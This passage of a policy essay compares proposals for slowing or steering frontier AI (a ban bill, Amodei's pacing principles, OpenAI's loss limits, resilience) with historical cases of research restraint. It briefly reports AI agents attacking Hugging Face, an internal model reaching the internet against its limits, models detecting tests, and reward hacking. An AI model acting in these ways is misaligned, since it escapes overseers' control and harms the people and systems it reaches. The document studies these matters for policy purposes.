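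The bill therefore uses other criteria besides the definition. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deception could be a very broad category, since many current models can deceive to some extent. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

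Sanders and Casar also say that AI models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If models can automate much of that research, the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 is already too narrow, because it mainly restricts training.

The bill is far from becoming law. It had no number on the day of its release, and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it. Common Dreams reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed rules to slow frontier AI but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied by promoting the bill again. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

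### Whether a ban must be permanent and total

Critics object that a ban is pointless if it will eventually end or if some developers can escape it. Suleyman's definition of containment sets a similar standard, which neither proposal meets. Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt that would eventually end. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, but it would bind only the United States until other countries agreed to join.

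A temporary ban can be worthwhile if people use the time to reduce the risk. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. After five years, the chance would be about 5.9%. If the research achieves nothing, the chance stays at 10%, and the ban only postpones both the danger and the benefits. It could leave the world worse off if an overhang builds up in the meantime.

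Whether a ban has to be total depends on how the harm happens. Every factory that stops emitting an ordinary pollutant makes the air cleaner, but a single developer of superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would have to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

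Six months is short but could still allow more testing. A partial ban might also make the race safer by reducing the number of competitors, as it usually would in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the teams in that model differ only in capability, whereas real developers also differ in how careful they are. If a ban removed mainly the careful ones, it could leave the race to people who would take more risks.

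## The case for steering and sequencing instead of stopping

Some people accept that most useful technologies will arrive eventually and try to change their order. If a vaccine exists before anyone can make a new virus, it protects people no matter who makes the virus, including a developer who would have ignored a ban.

### Differential technology development

Nick Bostrom proposed this approach, which he called differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that even if people cannot permanently stop a technology, they can influence how fast it advances relative to others. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent groups could build weapons. His proposal is consistent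 with his conjecture that humanity will eventually develop every important capability, because the order can still vary.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies. The paper considers how technologies affect each other, whereas most work on responsible innovation tries to shape one technology at a time. Its precedent is climate policy, in which governments favoured low-emission technologies that could replace dirtier ones. The paper distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. In virus research, a better-sealed laboratory would be a safety technology, a vaccine would be a defensive one, and a harmless test virus would be a substitute.

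A government that follows this advice has to foresee which technologies will matter and be able to influence when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are sometimes possible. Foresight may be the harder part where technologies combine, since the experts in Dwyer and Brough's study struggled to name combinations that nobody had named before.

### An example with numbers

Suppose people can design a dangerous new pathogen from 2030, a complete defence arrives in 2032, and each unprotected year carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through both years safely is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.75%.

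| Policy | Hazard arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2030 | 2032 | 9.75% |
| Defence a year sooner | 2030 | 2031 | 5% |
| Hazard a year later | 2031 | 2032 | 5% |
| Both of these | 2031 | 2031 | 0% |
| Everything a year later | 2031 | 2033 | 9.75% |

Only the length of the gap between the hazard and the defence matters here, so bringing the defence forward a year does as much good as delaying the hazard a year. A pause that delays both equally does not shorten the gap.

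Delaying the hazard is politically harder than bringing the defence forward, because delay imposes immediate losses on scientists, companies and patients, and it fails if another country goes ahead. Bringing the defence forward mainly costs money, spread across taxpayers, and does not require rivals to agree. The laboratories that receive the money also have a reason to protect the programme. But voters still see nothing happen if the defence works, and governments can be slow with defences too, as the 15-month delay to the American DNA screening policy shows.

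Bringing a defence forward by a year is worth as much as delaying the hazard by a year only if the defence is complete. If the defence only halves the yearly risk, having it a year earlier cuts that year's risk from 5% to 2.5%, while delaying the hazard cuts it from 5% to zero, so delay is worth twice as much. Extra funding also cannot bring forward a defence that nobody knows how to build.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic form in a 2023 essay. He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, although he also uses the "d" for "decentralized" and "democratic". He wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as air filters and vaccines against disease, and software that programmers can mathematically prove secure. His reason is partly that where attack is easy, people look to a strong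 central authority for protection, and that authority can itself become a danger.

In a second essay, in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment if legal liability proved too weak.

### Amodei's plan to pace frontier AI

In late 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to propose something similar for their own products. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He calls this pacing and says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

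Two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

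1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
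3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law in November. Diario TI describes them in detail in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would apply only to frontier companies.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
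2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cyber security, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them, as banks accept supervisors.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
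5. **Capability thresholds.** Regulators could block models that passed a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute but suggests no levels.

The waiting period is the most specific of these. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model by itself, and help from its newest model would double its pace. Without a wait, the work takes three months. With a 90-day wait, the company does the first half in three months without help and the second half in six weeks with it, so the next model arrives six weeks later. If the newest model makes the work ten times faster, the same wait delays the next model by nearly twelve weeks. The rule would therefore cause little delay while AI is a modest help to researchers and much more once AI does most of the research.

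Anthropic is testing a shorter version. It will keep models that advance the frontier out of research on their successors for 14 days after training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In the example where the pace doubles, that would delay the next model by a week.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and may extend the delay. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue and,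 according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), will make up some of the lost time.

Amodei has not supplied the details that would determine whether the legal principles make much difference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of them but doubts that they would constrain companies. He argues that a careless company could satisfy the law with a risk report that reveals little, and that the major companies already test their models before release. He adds that the evaluators now inside companies don't get the same access as employees, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

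### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's reply

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. First, there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each limit. Altman and Brockman reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

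A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well an AI model predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in text it has not trained on. Lower is better. Developers often use its logarithm, called loss. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

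Pachocki expects further large changes at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

He acknowledges several problems. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and OpenAI's come from its internal code. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Loss also leaves out what a model gains after pretraining.

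Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concentrated on that last problem. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Chinese site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, give the figures for four OpenAI models:

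| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's history shows the same weakness over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the company made almost all its progress after pretraining.

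A limit on loss alone could also make AI less safe. Developers might train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise a score instead of doing what people intended. Among four recent Claude models, the larger ones scored slightly better on an automated test of misalignment, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan warns that this is hard to interpret, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

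Kaplan would instead combine a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the results.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) found a simple way to cheat the limit. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to words containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would never reach the limit. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also expect unused methods to build up during the delay, which could then speed up progress afterwards. They still favour the proposal, because the delay would be worthwhile unless the faster progress did more harm than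 the extra time did good, and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

All these measures are proxies for risk, which is what people want to limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting risk directly, with outside assessors judging each company. Its illustrative limit, an existential risk below 1% a month, would still permit about 11% over a year. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1% from 0.1% or 5%, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the figure.

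### The companies' own interests

Amodei, Altman, Brockman, Pachocki and Kaplan all work for companies that the rules would bind. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) observes that a company loses customers if it slows down alone, but need not lose any if its competitors slow down too. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of its internal models connected to the internet during training, which it was not supposed to be able to do. OpenAI did not resume training for 11 days, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A cautious AI company, like the DNA seller who wanted Congress to regulate its trade, therefore has a legitimate reason to want a rule for everyone.

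There are also less respectable reasons to support a slowdown. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost flat between the end of September and the end of November, and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Such a company might welcome an agreement that let everyone spend less. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days before Amodei's second essay, so a reputation for caution was worth money to it. In September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back the products the subscribers had paid for.

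But a shared limit would also let weaker rivals catch up, so a leading company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to want one. Outsiders such as Larsen and colleagues reached similar conclusions about slowing down, and want stricter limits. The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how much a delay costs a company, and for the judgement that a complete pause would be undesirable, because a pause would end the business of the people making that judgement.

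### Building resilience instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society, but argue that its capabilities won't set the pace because people and organisations change slowly. They want a wide range of defences, including alignment, but centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the main goal of AI policy, and defines it as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover".

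The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor. Researchers develop new AI methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people learn to use the products, and the paper treats these as separate processes that move at different speeds. A model might be able to do an accountant's work long before accounting firms have changed their procedures, staff and legal responsibilities enough to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They also warned that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

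Resilience is attractive to a short-termist government. Spare hospital capacity, tested backups and quick outbreak detection help against many dangers, including some unrelated to AI. Voters can benefit from them before the next election, and a government can build them without knowing which forecast about AI is right.

But the slowness of organisations may not protect people equally against every danger. A hospital may need months to approve and install a security update, while a criminal who uses AI to find the flaw can act at once. When attackers adapt faster than defenders, slow organisations leave people unprotected for longer. Resilience also depends on enough surviving for people to recover, so it is a good answer to a wave of cyberattacks or a moderate epidemic but a poor one to the loss of control that Scher and colleagues fear. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that such outcomes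 depend on slow changes in society, governments will have time to notice trouble and respond. They will have less time if AI systems can do serious damage without organisations adopting them first, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on a small scale.

### Telling defence from offence

The approach depends on separating protective technology from dangerous technology, which is fairly easy with an air filter and much harder with a general-purpose model. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in both mathematics and cyber security appeared as OpenAI's models got better at one general task, predicting text, and that it was not clear in advance when they would. A developer who speeds up pretraining to help defenders probably helps attackers too.

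Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. An attacker looking for flaws to exploit would search in much the same way.

Governments and companies can still influence who gets a capability first. Anthropic's 14-day trial does this on a small scale. Once the company has judged a new model safe for internal use, it may use the model during those days for safety and security research, but not to build a better model. A government could ask developers to give hospitals, banks and software maintainers early access to a model that is good at finding flaws. This works only while the developer controls access, which rules out models whose weights are public. Early access also helps only if defenders can act on what they find before attackers get a similar tool.

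Steering therefore looks more practical when it targets safeguards outside the AI model. Nobody knows how to pretrain a model with only the biological knowledge useful for defense, but a government can buy vaccines, improve ventilation and require DNA sellers to screen their orders.

### When safety research adds capability

Work on safety can also bring the hazard closer. According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. Better methods for one are likely to help with the other. In its 2022 InstructGPT research, for example, OpenAI trained models on human feedback to follow people's intentions more closely. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of an ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion. The method improved safety in some respects, and soon afterwards it helped make ChatGPT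 popular, which brought much more money into the field.

Safety research can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a project that brings the defence forward by six months and the hazard forward by two still closes the gap by four. If it brings the hazard forward by eight, it makes things worse. But nobody can measure these effects precisely, and companies have a commercial reason to prefer safety work that also improves their products. Funders who worry about this can favour work with less commercial value, such as methods for catching a model that deceives its users, or better protection for model weights.

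### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive people, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

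That answer is plausible, and better than most earlier ones, but it doesn't fit easily with what he proposes. A six-week delay is between a ninth and a seventeenth of the time he wants. He also accepts, in a passage that Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. He puts that lead at six to 12 months, so even if American companies gave up all of it, they would gain a year at most. To get two years, the United States would have to extend its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

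Extra time also helps only if the protective work advances faster than the dangerous work. Pachocki expects AI to speed up research on alignment and monitoring, but probably not by enough to keep pace with pretraining if developers let pretraining accelerate as fast as it can. This is a reason to tie a delay to a result instead of a date. Pachocki's limit would stay in place until researchers had a better way to monitor models, whereas a 90-day wait would end even if they had learned nothing. Such a limit could last for years if the research went badly. Companies would then face heavy pressure to decide that a weaker result was good enough, so it would matter a great deal who decided. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't name anyone.

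## What happened when governments restrained research at home

Pachocki's idea of holding AI back until researchers reach a milestone has a precedent in biology. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to stop certain genetic experiments until someone could judge the risks. Most of the work resumed within about a year under new rules. Three later cases of restraint, in pathogen research, gene editing and nuclear power, lasted longer and ended less neatly.

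### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. For instance, a bacterium given the human insulin gene can produce insulin.

The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a workshop about plans to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz was curious whether bacteria would copy the virus. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

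In 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on gene editing, one kind would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the other would do the same with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume work with precautions matched to the supposed risk of each experiment.

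The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned that agreement into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, the highest requiring airlocks and protective clothing. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, chose guidelines over a law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he wanted rules he could revise as knowledge improved, and expected scientists to follow them partly for fear of losing their grants. The guidelines at first applied only to research the NIH funded, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most private companies complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine attributes their compliance to pressure from regulators.

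Many politicians wanted stricter controls on recombinant DNA research. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, including proposals for licences and a total moratorium, but Congress passed none of them. At the request of the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT suspended work at the second-highest containment level while a citizens' board studied the danger. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

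The NIH then loosened the rules in steps, starting in December 1978, after concluding that the originals were stricter than necessary. In January 1980 it relaxed precautions for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. Two prominent scientists proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but in 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

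This is a fairly good answer to the Collingridge dilemma. The scientists acted before anyone had proved harm, which was a reasonable risk because the rules were easy to undo. The halt delayed researchers by some months, and the stricter laboratories were expensive and inconvenient for about five years. By accepting guidelines, the scientists also avoided harsher laws.

The recombinant DNA case is weaker evidence that restraint can survive when the danger is real. The experiments turned out to be safe, so nobody had to keep giving up something valuable. Commercial interest was also growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces how an early gene-cloning experiment sharpened the conflict between safety and profit. In June 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. The safety record was probably reason enough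 to loosen the rules, but the biochemist Erwin Chargaff reasonably objected that the agency paying for the research should not also regulate it.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over gain-of-function research is about experiments that could make a virus deadlier or easier to catch. Supporters hope to learn which mutations to watch for and to prepare vaccines in advance. Opponents fear that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent, and think researchers might learn as much from safer methods, such as computer modelling.

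In 2011 news emerged that two NIH-funded teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Three years later a series of accidents at government laboratories, unrelated to those experiments, renewed alarm. In one, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked others doing such work to pause voluntarily.

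The pause in funding for gain-of-function research affected few projects. The NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, 2025), and 7 of the 18 affected projects later received exemptions (Congressional Research Service, shorter brief, 2025). The U.S. Government (2014) aimed to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted 38 months, until the NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017 (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

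Advisers used some of that time to commission a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits. A six-page framework followed, with eight criteria for deciding what to fund. One required that no equally effective and safer method could answer the research question. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch quickly pointed out a flaw in this criterion. If the question is whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it, so the criterion would exclude nothing.

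Reviewers refused some work, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists only four projects that it ever reviewed under the framework. Two had been subject to the 2014 pause, during which their researchers spent the money on other studies. HHS approved both with changes. It rejected the risky parts of the other two, one referred in 2019 and the other in 2024.

What the rules covered mattered more than how strictly officials enforced them. The NIH reportedly decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus. Critics thought both should have applied. The dispute became national after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, although nobody has established where the pandemic began.

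The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes it to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan, and notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. It never took effect. Universities had prepared for it to start on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), but President Trump signed an order replacing it on 5 May.

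The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the previous administration of recklessness, called for suspending federally funded work that it classed as dangerous, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, which took them 441. In the meantime, the NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis, which most people would not associate with an engineered pandemic. It also reported that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostic tests.

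*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Less clear cases go to a new outside review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no.

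Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. Lipsitch told Science that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). An ASM officer argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy also leaves a large gap in the oversight of privately funded research. Trump's order had asked for a strategy on such research within 180 days, but 14 months later the policy left the matter to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such work would take a new law.

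| Change | Recent scare | Recent change of government |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, October 2014 | Bird flu experiments and laboratory accidents | None |
| End of pause, December 2017 | None | Yes, 11 months earlier |
| Broader policy, May 2024 | COVID-19 | None |
| Suspensions, May 2025 | COVID-19, five years on | Yes, less than four months earlier |
| Funding ban, July 2026 | None | None; it carried out the 2025 order |

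Scares explain the tighter rules better than elections do, though each response took years. The change of president in 2017 made little difference, because Trump's first administration finished a process that Obama's had begun, using guidance that Obama's officials had issued in their last days in office. In 2025, after the pandemic had made the subject partisan, the new administration scrapped its predecessor's policy a day before the policy was due to take effect.

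Short-term politics did not prevent restraint here, and in 2025 it probably encouraged it, because many voters remembered COVID-19 and only a small group of scientists lost money. The bigger problem was that the rules were unstable, because the next president can easily rewrite funding conditions. Laboratories spent a year preparing for rules that never came into force, then waited more than a year to learn what would replace them.

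### Heritable human genome editing

Editing a gene in an embryo can change every cell of the resulting person, including the cells that pass genes to the next generation. The tool CRISPR–Cas9 made this much cheaper and more precise after 2012. Scientists reacted much as they had in the 1970s; in both episodes, according to *Trust in Science*, informal discussions led to a published call for restraint and then to a large conference. The organisers of the first international summit, in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed.

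In the same month, Congress passed a spending bill with a clause that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do it. The clause expires with each year's budget, but Congress has kept renewing it. Opponents of the technology have only had to defend the clause, which is easier than passing a new law. Other countries had banned the practice outright, some decades earlier.

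In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The medical case was poor, since doctors already had reliable ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. Scientists around the world condemned him. In March 2019 a group that included two of CRISPR's pioneers called for a worldwide moratorium of fixed length, although others thought the existing consensus was enough. A third edited child was born that year, and in December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. China then made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

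The norm failed to stop one determined scientist but then held, with no further births made public by 2025. That is impressive because many fertility clinics could probably attempt the technique, and it requires no scarce material that officials could guard. But few people wanted embryo editing, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. American startups had begun raising private money for embryo-editing research by 2025. If they find customers, the norm will face a harder test than it did with He Jiankui.

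He Jiankui's case also shows that whether punishment is enough depends largely on how much damage a single violation can do. Three children may live with the effects of his unsafe experiment, a serious but limited wrong. If he had instead made and released a contagious virus, his prison sentence would have come far too late to contain the harm.

### Nuclear power

Since about 1970, safety rules, lawsuits and local opposition have made American nuclear reactors slower and more expensive to build, although American governments never decided to stop nuclear power. Utilities finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978, and orders had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Federal regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The first reactor to open under the later approvals, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation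 in 2023, seven years late.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in construction costs. That probably gives regulation too much of the blame. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates are especially damaging to a plant that takes ten years to build. Some projects were also badly managed. But when regulation delays construction, each extra year adds interest.

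Korzekwa's account of what followed is more persuasive. Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose the first reactors cost $5,000 per kilowatt and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After three doublings, the cost is $2,560. If opposition stops construction after only one, it stays at $4,000, and the next buyer has a good reason to choose coal or gas. With fewer orders, builders learn less, so the price stays high and discourages further orders. American and French reactor costs followed the usual downward curve until about 1970, then rose, though much more gradually in France.

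A limit on using a technology can therefore slow its development without a ban on research. It is also easier politically, since officials can add one safety rule at a time and nobody has to defend a decision to give up nuclear power. The drawback is that no government weighed the danger of reactors against the resulting higher electricity prices and dirtier air near coal plants. Korzekwa thinks public support for the present safety regime is "gravely mistaken".

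The restraint has lasted about fifty years and is now weakening. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and Trump ordered the regulator to move faster in 2025, partly because data centres need so much electricity.

### AI Impacts on resisted technologies

Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power as one of three cases for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. The group looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but pursued slowly or not at all.

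The most valuable, by their figures, was solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. The third was human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines over a month earlier, which Korzekwa thinks could have prevented thousands of deaths and been worth billions to trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa also estimates that some countries lose tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by restraining nuclear power.

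Korzekwa says these numbers are rough, and they overstate the temptation. A vaccine maker would not have earned a trillion dollars by finishing a month sooner, because most of the benefit would have gone to people who avoided infection and to businesses that could reopen. Korzekwa can't tell whether whoever abandoned restraint would have gained closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show real resistance to temptation. The geoengineering figure also assumes that the method works without serious side effects, which its opponents dispute. Heninger chose cases where restraint had happened, so they can't show how often it does.

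Politicians and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the scientific view, and in a young field a few respected people can define it. A norm that depends on so few people is easy to establish but can disappear just as quickly. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers published each year had risen more than twentyfold.

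Korzekwa also describes an incentive that works against the usual short-termism. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Elected politicians have the opposite incentive, because restraining a technology brings immediate complaints and little credit later. If both patterns hold, the hard part is creating a regulator with the power to block a technology. Once it exists, it may be too cautious, as critics believe American nuclear regulation is.

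### The four cases compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Pathogen experiments | Heritable editing | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What set it off | A planned experiment | Bird flu studies, laboratory accidents, COVID-19 | A cheap new tool, then three births | Safety fears, later accidents |
| Who acted | Scientists, then the NIH | The White House and the NIH | Scientists, legislators, a Chinese court | Regulators, courts, local opponents |
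| Who bore the cost | Biologists | Virologists, tuberculosis researchers, perhaps patients | A few couples | Utilities, electricity customers, people near coal plants |
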